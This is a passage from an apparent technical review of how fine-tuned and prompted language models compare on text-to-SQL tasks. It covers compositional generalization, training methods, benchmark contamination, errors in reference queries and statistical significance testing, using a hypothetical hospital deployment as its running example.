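| CodeS, prompted with three examples | 61.5 | 78.0 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| CodeS, fine-tuned on data for the new database | 71.4 | 85.7 | 51.5 | 64.9 |
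| GPT-3.5, prompted with three examples and column comments | 57.1 | 84.6 | 51.5 | 62.8 |

On the bank database, the Spider specialist trailed the prompted copy of the same model by 50 points in execution accuracy but by only about four in human judgment, so most of its apparent errors were differences in convention, such as which columns to return. On the academic database, it trailed by about 15 points on both measures, so it made more real mistakes there. Fine-tuning improved the model's score on Spider by 8.5 points, but this gain did not carry over to either database.

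The comparison isn't fully matched, however, because the three examples in the prompt appear to come from the new databases. If so, the prompted copy saw what queries on those databases look like, which the Spider specialist had no chance to learn. The results may therefore reflect the value of examples from the new databases more than the value of prompting.

Local examples were also useful for training. Li and colleagues started with only 30 hand-written examples and used GPT-3.5 and query templates to generate about 5,000 question–query pairs for each new database. CodeS was eight to ten points more accurate when fine-tuned on these pairs than when prompted. Human judges rated the fine-tuned model about as good as GPT-3.5 prompted with only three examples and some comments on the column names. A single CodeS model trained on Spider, BIRD and both new datasets had similar accuracy, so a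 hospital with several databases might not need a separate model for each.

### Solved examples in a specialist's prompt

If the hospital already has a model fine-tuned on Spider, the simplest way to use local examples would be to put them in its prompt. Gao and colleagues tested whether a model can still use such examples after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models on Spider's 8,659 training examples, with no solved examples in the input, then tested them with zero to five in the prompt. The table shows execution accuracy on Spider's development questions when the prompt included each solved example's schema, question and query.

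| Model | No examples, % | One, % | Three, % | Five, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.0 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.3 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA-13B, fine-tuned | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the original models' accuracy by about 18 points but lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by two to five. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to prompts without examples. Fine-tuning therefore removes some of a general model's flexibility, even when it raises benchmark accuracy by more than 45 points.

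The loss might be smaller at the hospital. The examples in this test covered other databases and resembled the data the models had just trained on, so they added little new information. A solved query over the hospital's own tables would add much more. The hospital could also choose a specialist trained with examples in its input, such as SQLoom, whose input includes similar verified questions and their queries.

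### New combinations of familiar parts

A hospital's questions may combine familiar operations in ways that do not appear in the training data. For example, a specialist model may have been trained on queries that rank rows and queries that join three tables, but not on any query that does both. *Compositional generalization* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) measured compositional generalization on four tasks that translate sentences into formal expressions. GeoQuery consists of questions about geography, COGS of sentences to turn into logical forms, CFQ of questions to turn into SPARQL queries, and SMCalFlow-CS of requests to a calendar assistant. The researchers left out text-to-SQL because it also requires matching the question to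 a database schema, which would complicate the results.

The experiments used Google's PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter version was both fine-tuned and prompted, and the 540-billion-parameter version was prompted. The prompts contained as many similar training examples as would fit, about 12 to 60 on average depending on the task. The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged where a task has three versions of a test.

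| Test | 62B fine-tuned, % | 62B prompted, % | 540B prompted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, standard questions | 92.5 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 85.1 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| GeoQuery, very different combinations | 72.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| GeoQuery, test of query length | 44.2 | 40.6 | 57.9 |
| COGS, familiar sentence structures | 100.0 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| COGS, new structures | 93.6 | 44.8 | 58.8 |
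| CFQ, random questions | 99.2 | 33.2 | 55.0 |
| CFQ, very different combinations | 53.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Calendar, requests about one subject | 81.7 | 48.3 | 59.2 |
| Calendar, two subjects combined | 51.1 | 6.4 | 11.7 |

When both copies have 62 billion parameters, the fine-tuned copy scores higher on every test, and its lead often grows under the shift. On GeoQuery, the lead grows from 11 points on standard questions to about 20 on new templates and very different combinations. On COGS, it grows from 37 points to 49. On CFQ, it shrinks from 66 points to 49, but the prompted copy scored only 33% before the shift, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

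Awadalla and colleagues found the opposite in question answering, where the specialists' large lead disappeared on other datasets. One likely reason is that these tests rearrange the queries but keep the same output language, which the fine-tuned copy had learned from thousands of examples on most tasks. The prompted copy had to infer it from a few dozen examples, and such languages are rare in pretraining data. On COGS, for instance, the prompted models lost 29 points by confusing how the output represents "a boy", "the boy" and a name. SQL is much more common in pretraining data, so a prompted model should have less trouble with it.

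Model size also affected the two methods differently. The smallest fine-tuned model in the study, a T5 with 60 million parameters, averaged 82.5% on GeoQuery's new templates, and so did a T5 with 11 billion. On the same questions, prompted PaLM rose from 30.0% with 8 billion parameters to 76.6% with 540 billion. The smallest T5 therefore outscored a PaLM model 9,000 times its size, though only PaLM's accuracy was still rising with size. The general models of 2026 are much stronger than PaLM, so these scores are not estimates of what they can do.

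Prompting had already outperformed fine-tuning on one of these tests, GeoQuery's length test, where PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 57.9% and no fine-tuned model scored above 44.2%. Models tend to write outputs that are too short on this kind of test. On GeoQuery, larger fine-tuned T5 models wrote even shorter outputs, while larger prompted models wrote longer ones. If the hospital needs longer queries than Spider's, this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a specialist model.

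Larger fine-tuned models were also more likely to repeat patterns from training. When asked which river flows through a place, the T5 with 11 billion parameters wrote an expression for a river *located in* it. The expression for "located in" followed the word "river" 51 times in the training outputs, while the correct expression followed it four times. In 72% of that model's errors on the same test, the wrong sequence was more common in training than the right one. A text-to-SQL specialist could make a similar mistake by joining two tables through the columns that Spider usually uses, even if the question requires different ones.

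The prompted models' scores depend heavily on which examples the prompt includes. On combined calendar requests, the largest PaLM scored 11.7% with examples chosen by their similarity to the request, but 45.6% with examples that Qiu and colleagues chose by looking at the correct answer. Someone writing a prompt doesn't have the correct answer, but the difference suggests how to choose better examples. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the most similar example might be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", but only "Who is my manager?" shows how to look up a manager. A hospital should likewise pick examples that cover the tables and operations its staff are likely to need, rather than many versions of one question.

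Qiu and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Most of the differences between fine-tuning and prompting at 62 billion parameters are too large to be explained by chance.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Fine-tuning can also store information about a particular database in a model's weights. Soni and colleagues did this with their cricket service's schema so that they could leave the schema out of the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a model uses information from fine-tuning and from the prompt. The experiments mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model from Google, and facts absent from its pretraining data.

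One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, every training sentence gives the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". The test gives the description and asks which of four names fits. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning on the dataset, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training had included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names.

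Prompting was also better on most of the other tests, though by a smaller margin. One test used real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by made-up words. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data. With a smaller Gemini model, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including ones that required combining two facts.

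In the tests with the largest datasets, the prompted model had less information because the researchers included only about an eighth of the documents. Including them all made the prompt so long that accuracy suffered. Made-up words also put the prompted model at a disadvantage, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense greatly reduced its accuracy. Prompting might have a larger advantage with real column names and medical terms.

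This is mainly a reason for the hospital to keep the schema in the prompt. A model that has only learned "`adm_dt` holds the date of admission" might fail to find `adm_dt` when a nurse asks about admission dates. A typical Spider specialist avoids this problem because it receives the schema with each question.

The researchers largely fixed the problem by adding to the training data. They had a language model restate each fact in other words and in reverse, and draw conclusions from several facts together. The model fine-tuned on this larger dataset often matched or outperformed the prompted one. A hospital that wants to store its schema in a model's weights could similarly train the model on descriptions that go from column to meaning and from meaning to column.

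Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching a procedure, which is closer to writing SQL. The model had to rewrite mathematical expressions by invented rules, for example turning 35ˣ into x³⁵. Prompting was better with few examples, but adding more steadily improved fine-tuning and hardly improved prompting. New combinations of rules reduced accuracy only slightly, unlike in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The difference may come partly from scoring, because Lampinen and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one.

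### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuned models above learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of the reference answer, whereas reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. For text-to-SQL, the two aims can be written as

supervised fine-tuning: maximize log p(reference query | question)

reinforcement learning: maximize Σ p(query | question) × reward(query)

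where p is the probability the model assigns to a query and the sum covers every query it could write.

Suppose the reference query contains `population > 1000000` and the model writes `population >= 1000001`. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model's version less likely, although it is correct. If reinforcement learning uses a reward that depends only on the query's result, both versions get the same reward, so the reward does not favor the reference version. Reinforcement learning could therefore preserve more of the general model's way of writing queries, which may help on new databases.

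Training with a reward doesn't remove every cause of poor robustness. If matching a question's words to column names gives the right result for most training questions, the reward will strengthen that shortcut too. The model will still learn which columns the benchmark's annotators preferred to return, because a query with an extra column fails.

Two of the strong specialists described earlier, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and ReViSQL-K2.6, were trained with reinforcement learning. Their scores, including Arctic's much lower accuracy on health records than on Spider, don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the base model and the training questions also affect accuracy. For a fair test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with reinforcement learning and one with another training method, and compare both on databases from sources not used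 in training.

### Prompt tuning and weight averaging

Developers can also limit how much fine-tuning changes a general model. *Prompt tuning* leaves all the weights as they are and trains only a short sequence of numbers that goes in front of each input, in place of written instructions. It is still a form of training on the task, but it can't distort the pretrained features in the way Kumar and colleagues describe. Qiu and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on the T5 with 11 billion parameters:

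| Test | Full fine-tuning, % | Prompt tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, standard questions | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| GeoQuery, very different combinations | 67.6 | 81.2 |
| CFQ, very different combinations | 36.7 | 38.1 |
| COGS, new structures | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Calendar, two subjects combined | 59.2 | 23.6 |

On GeoQuery, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning score nearly the same on standard questions, but prompt tuning is 14 points better on very different combinations. It is far worse on the calendar task, where only 32 of about 21,000 training examples combined two subjects. Full fine-tuning apparently learned more from those few examples. Prompt tuning also needs a large model. With the 60-million-parameter T5, it scored zero on CFQ's random questions, while full fine-tuning scored 99.4%. Prompt tuning might suit a hospital that wants to adapt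 a large open model, but probably not one that needs a very small parser.

WiSE-FT, the method that gave good results for CLIP, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and then averages the weights from before and after:

averaged weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × fine-tuned weights

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. If training moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and a is 0.25, the averaged weight is 0.3. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. In the image tests described earlier, the averaged model was more accurate than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model, on ImageNet and on average under distribution shift.

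A hospital could try this with a specialist built on an open model, since averaging needs both sets of weights. It could compare averaged models with several values of a on its own labeled questions, without further training. The CLIP results may not carry over to text-to-SQL, though. An image classifier only has to rank the right class first, while one wrong column name can make a whole query wrong, and an averaged model might make more of these small mistakes.

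## Leaked test data, wrong reference answers and small samples

In the invented hospital example, Model S leads Model P by only two points after the shift. Flaws in a test can easily create or hide a lead that small, and several of these flaws favor one kind of model over the other.

### Test items in the pretraining data

Spider's development questions, reference queries and databases have been public for years, so developers may have trained general models on them without meaning to. The presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data is called *contamination*. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) looked for it in GPT-3.5, whose training data is not public. For comparison, they wrote Termite, a set of 202 questions over ten new databases, and encrypted it to keep it out of later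 training data. Termite's databases resemble Spider's in size and in their share of abbreviated column names. Ten people who know SQL also did about equally well on both sets when picking the right query from three options (91% correct for Spider, 94% for Termite).

To test for leakage, the researchers hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked GPT-3.5 to restore them. It restored 33.4% of the names in Spider's databases and 13.2% in Termite's. For two of Spider's 20 databases, it restored every name. A model can guess some names from the rest of the table, so Termite's 13.2% is a rough estimate of the share it can restore by guessing alone.

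They then had GPT-3.5 answer both sets of questions zero-shot. They repeated the test after removing the sample rows and the foreign keys, which specify how tables link. A model that has memorized a database should need this information less.

| Difficulty | Spider, % | Termite, % | Spider after removal, % | Termite after removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
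| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-3.5 was 10 to 20 points less accurate on Termite than on Spider, except on the hardest questions, where there was no difference. Averaged over the four difficulty levels, the removal lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on Spider and 5.8 on Termite.

These results make contamination likely, but they don't show how much accuracy it added. Scores varied widely between databases, and the 10-point gap on medium questions is only slightly larger than its standard error of about nine points. The largest loss after the removal was 12 points, or about six answers, on Termite's easy questions. These questions use a single table, so missing links can't explain the loss.

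The effect of a leak on a comparison depends on which test set leaked. Suppose a leak adds 10 points to Model P's score. If only the benchmark leaked, P's real accuracy there is 66% instead of 76%, and P loses nothing under the shift, where it scores 68%. If only the shifted set leaked, P's real accuracy there is 58%, and its drop is 18 points instead of eight, which is larger than Model S's 15. BOSS may contain leaked test data, as Yuan and colleagues warn, and gpt-3.5-turbo's average lead on its OOD sets was small.

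A specialist built on a pretrained model inherits any contamination in that model. SQLoom's base model, Qwen3-1.7B, is several years newer than Spider. Keeping the development questions out of fine-tuning doesn't remove anything the base model learned about them in pretraining. Contamination can also make either kind of model look robust to rewording. Spider-Syn rewords Spider's questions but keeps the original SQL queries, so a model that has memorized a query can still give the right answer.

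Edits that change the correct query are a better check for memorization. After Dr.Spider's query edits, Codex still answered correctly on most of the questions it had gotten right before, which is hard to explain by memorization alone. Writing new questions about public databases only partly solves the problem, because a model may already know the databases, which isn't a concern with the hospital's private records.

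### Errors in the reference queries

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 (52.8%) of the 498 questions in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 (62.8%) of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. An AI agent examined each item by running queries on the database, and SQL experts then checked every problem it reported and looked for similar ones.

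The definition of an error is broad. About 30% of the faulty BIRD items have an ambiguous question or don't specify the output clearly. Others are plainly wrong. For example, one reference query answers a question about grades 1 through 12 with enrollment figures that include kindergarten.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD development questions at random, corrected the 48 with errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. The rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.32. Four of the systems generate SQL with a fine-tuned model, and the other 12 prompt a general one. The average scores of the two groups are:

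| Systems | Original questions, % | Only reference queries corrected, % | Everything corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned | 60.8 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| Twelve prompted | 62.9 | 72.4 | 73.1 |

The prompted systems' lead grew from about two points to ten. Most of that change appears in the middle column, where the systems received the same questions and only the reference queries changed. Some comparisons reversed. For example, the fine-tuned CSC-SQL beat CHESS, which prompts GPT-4o, 67% to 62% on the original questions but lost 74% to 81% after full correction.

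On two of the 100 questions, a wrong reference query favored the specialist, CodeS. The annotators had left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, so their queries could count the same thing more than once. CodeS also left it out and was marked correct, while CHESS wrote a better query and was marked wrong. Correcting the two references reversed all four results. CodeS may have learned this error from BIRD's training questions, since its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

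This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because most of the prompted systems used GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Alpha-SQL, which prompts a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, gained 13 points from the corrections, while OmniSQL, a fine-tuned model of the same size, gained nine. Two prompted systems lost two points each. Both include solved examples in their prompts, and such examples can also pass on annotators' habits. Correction doesn't always favor general models. ReViSQL-K2.6, a specialist trained on corrected BIRD questions, beat newer general models on a corrected version of Mini-Dev.

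Spider has similar errors. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, reviewed 102 development questions that both DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, and a version of Picard built on T5-large had failed by execution accuracy. Two annotators who didn't know the source of each query accepted 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries, 25.5% of Picard's and 67.3% of the reference queries. These judgments would add about 8 points to DIN-SQL's score and 2.5 to Picard's over all 1,034 development questions.

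The exact figures should be read with some caution because the annotators, Pourreza and Rafiei, had also developed DIN-SQL and didn't review questions that only one system had failed. Still, their error analysis agrees with the CodeS example. Picard's mistakes with ties, grouping and nested queries followed the same pattern as the mistakes in the reference queries.

Switching benchmarks doesn't always avoid wrong reference answers. *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) used Spider instead of BIRD because of BIRD's annotation errors, but *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) describes questionable reference queries in Spider too. Revising a benchmark can also leave many errors in place. XLANG Lab's July 2025 revision of the Snow questions lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six questions, though the lab updated the reference queries later that year.

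Errors in training data can have the same effect. Before training SQLoom, Fu and colleagues corrected 378 Spider training annotations that an AI agent had flagged as wrong or misleading. They kept the official labels for testing, so SQLoom could lose points for a correct answer wherever the test questions contain the same errors.

### Annotators' conventions

Even a correct reference query often depends on a choice that the question leaves open. For example, if several students tie for the highest grade, a query can return one of them or all of them. A specialist model can learn the annotators' preference in training, while a prompted model has to guess it.

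*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) found that when several rows tie, the reference queries written by Spider's and BIRD's own annotators usually return one, while those for questions that Spider took from two older collections usually return all of them. One in ten of BIRD's development questions has a different answer under another reading. On 79 questions where both readings are valid, four prompted models averaged 25% when only the reference answer was accepted and 57% when an answer to either reading was. Those questions make up about 5% of BIRD's development set, so accepting both readings would raise the models' overall scores by less than two points.

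In a separate test with 204 ambiguous requests, when Xu and colleagues explicitly asked a model for a reading it had left out of its answer, it wrote the correct query 72% to 94% of the time. Models therefore score low on such questions mostly because they fail to guess which reading the annotators chose, not because they lack skill with SQL.

Conventions could lower a model's score more on Spider. Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote 206 of the 1,034 reference queries so that they returned all tied rows or grouped rows unambiguously. The revised set scored 92.3% against the original references, so a model that followed these conventions and made no mistakes could lose almost eight points.

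Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSQL*, cleaned up WikiSQL, a collection of about 80,000 single-table questions. They tested general models with no examples and with five, then fine-tuned several of them:

| Model | No examples, % | Five examples, % | Fine-tuned, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5.7 | 22.4 | Over 90 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 53.4 | Over 90 |
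| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion | 24.7 | 62.1 | Over 90 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9 | 64.3 | Over 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3 | 71.8 | About 78 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88.4 | 86.6 | – |

The fine-tuned scores cover only WikiSQL's test questions, while the prompted scores cover either 1,000 random questions or the whole collection. Small differences between columns, such as the one between DeepSeek R1 and the fine-tuned models, therefore mean little.

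Prompted models often wrote unnecessary subqueries and aliases for questions about one table, and some used functions that the database system didn't support. Complexity alone doesn't lower execution accuracy, but each unnecessary part can introduce an error.

Phi gained 37 points from five examples, probably mostly by learning the query format and style the benchmark expects, since five examples can't teach a model much SQL. Fine-tuning then added at least 28 points, some of which may reflect wrong habits. For the question "How many people attended when the opponent was twins?", the reference query counts matching rows instead of adding up the attendance figures, and Pihulski and colleagues left errors of this type in the cleaned set. On such questions, a specialist that has learned to write `COUNT` after "how many" is marked correct, while a general model that adds up the figures is marked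 wrong.

Researchers can distinguish learning the task from learning the benchmark's conventions by stating the conventions in the prompt or by having people judge the queries. If most of a specialist's lead then disappears, the lead came mainly from learning the conventions. Those conventions can lower a specialist's score outside its own benchmark, as they did for the Spider-trained CodeS model on the bank database.

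### Wrong queries that return the right result

Execution accuracy can also be too generous. Suppose a nurse asks how many patients have stayed in cardiology, and a table called `stays` has one row for each stay. Only the first of these queries is correct, because the second counts a patient again for every return visit:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM stays
WHERE ward = 'cardiology'

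SELECT COUNT(*) FROM stays
WHERE ward = 'cardiology'
```

| Database | Rows in `stays` | Correct query | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patient 1, cardiology; patient 2, cardiology; patient 3, surgery | 2 | 2 |
| Generated | Patient 1, cardiology; patient 1, cardiology; patient 3, surgery | 1 | 2 |

The wrong query passes on the original database because nobody in it stayed in cardiology twice. It fails under test-suite accuracy because the two queries return different results on the generated database. Ranaldi and colleagues used up to 1,000 generated databases for each original.

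Reference queries that return nothing are especially easy to match by accident. Almost half of WikiSQL's original reference queries returned nothing, mostly because they capitalized a name differently from the table. On those questions, a query that misspelled the name would also have returned nothing and been marked correct.

This flaw can favor either kind of model. It accounted for much of the prompted SQL-PaLM's lead over the fine-tuned version on Spider-Syn. But it may particularly affect specialists trained by reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues point out that a reward based on one database also goes to wrong queries that happen to return the right result there, so training can reinforce their errors.

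If the reference query is wrong, generated databases can't help and can make the scoring worse. If the annotator had written `COUNT(*)` for the nurse's question, the correct query would pass on the original database but fail on the generated one. The references therefore need checking first. Jin and Zhu checked their references and also changed the data behind six of their 100 questions to expose wrong queries. This lowered the average score by about 1.3 points and hardly changed the ranking.

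### Sample size and paired comparisons

Chance can also decide a comparison, especially on a small test. Suppose the hospital tests models A and B on the same 200 questions. Both are right on 130 and both are wrong on 26. A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 14, so A scores 80% and B scores 72%:

gap = (30 − 14) ÷ 200 = 8 percentage points

McNemar's test uses only the 44 questions on which exactly one model is right. If the models were equally accurate, those questions should split about evenly, like 44 coin tosses. With b for the questions that only A gets right and c for those that only B gets right,

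z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 16 ÷ √44 ≈ 2.4

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one beyond 2.4 about 2% of the time. A is therefore probably the better model, but the size of its lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14 points.

The result of this test depends on both the gap and the number of questions that only one model got right. If A alone were right on 60 questions and B alone on 44, the gap would still be eight points, but z would fall to 1.6.

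Many papers publish only totals. The smallest test set in Dr.Spider has 119 items, with edits such as "the longest" for "the greatest number of year". Before the edits, Picard got 70 items right and Codex 82. Afterward Picard got 67 and Codex 55, so a 12-item lead for Codex became a 12-item lead for Picard. To test Picard's lead after the edits, we need the number of items that only one of the models got right:

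| Overlap between the models' correct answers | Items that only one model got right | z |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 12 | 3.5 |
| What chance would produce | About 60 | 1.5 |
| As small as possible | 116 | 1.1 |

Picard's lead after the edits could therefore be strong evidence or very weak evidence, and the published totals don't reveal which.

The totals are more informative about each model's own loss. Codex got 27 fewer items right overall after the edits. That gives a z of at least 2.7, however its correct answers before and after overlap, so the loss is hard to attribute to chance. Picard got three fewer right, which gives a z of at most 1.7, so its loss could easily be chance. These results don't prove that Codex lost more than Picard. Testing that directly would require both models' results on every item before and after the edits.

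These calculations also treat the 119 items as independent, but some may be paraphrases of the same Spider question. If so, the z values overstate the strength of the evidence. Also, comparing two equally accurate models on all 17 kinds of edit should produce about one difference that passes the 5% threshold by chance.

Confirming a small lead takes many questions. If one of the hospital's two candidates is right and the other wrong on 22% of questions, as in the example with A and B, a two-point lead would need about 2,100 questions to reach a z of 1.96. With 200 questions, the lead would have to be about 6.5 points.
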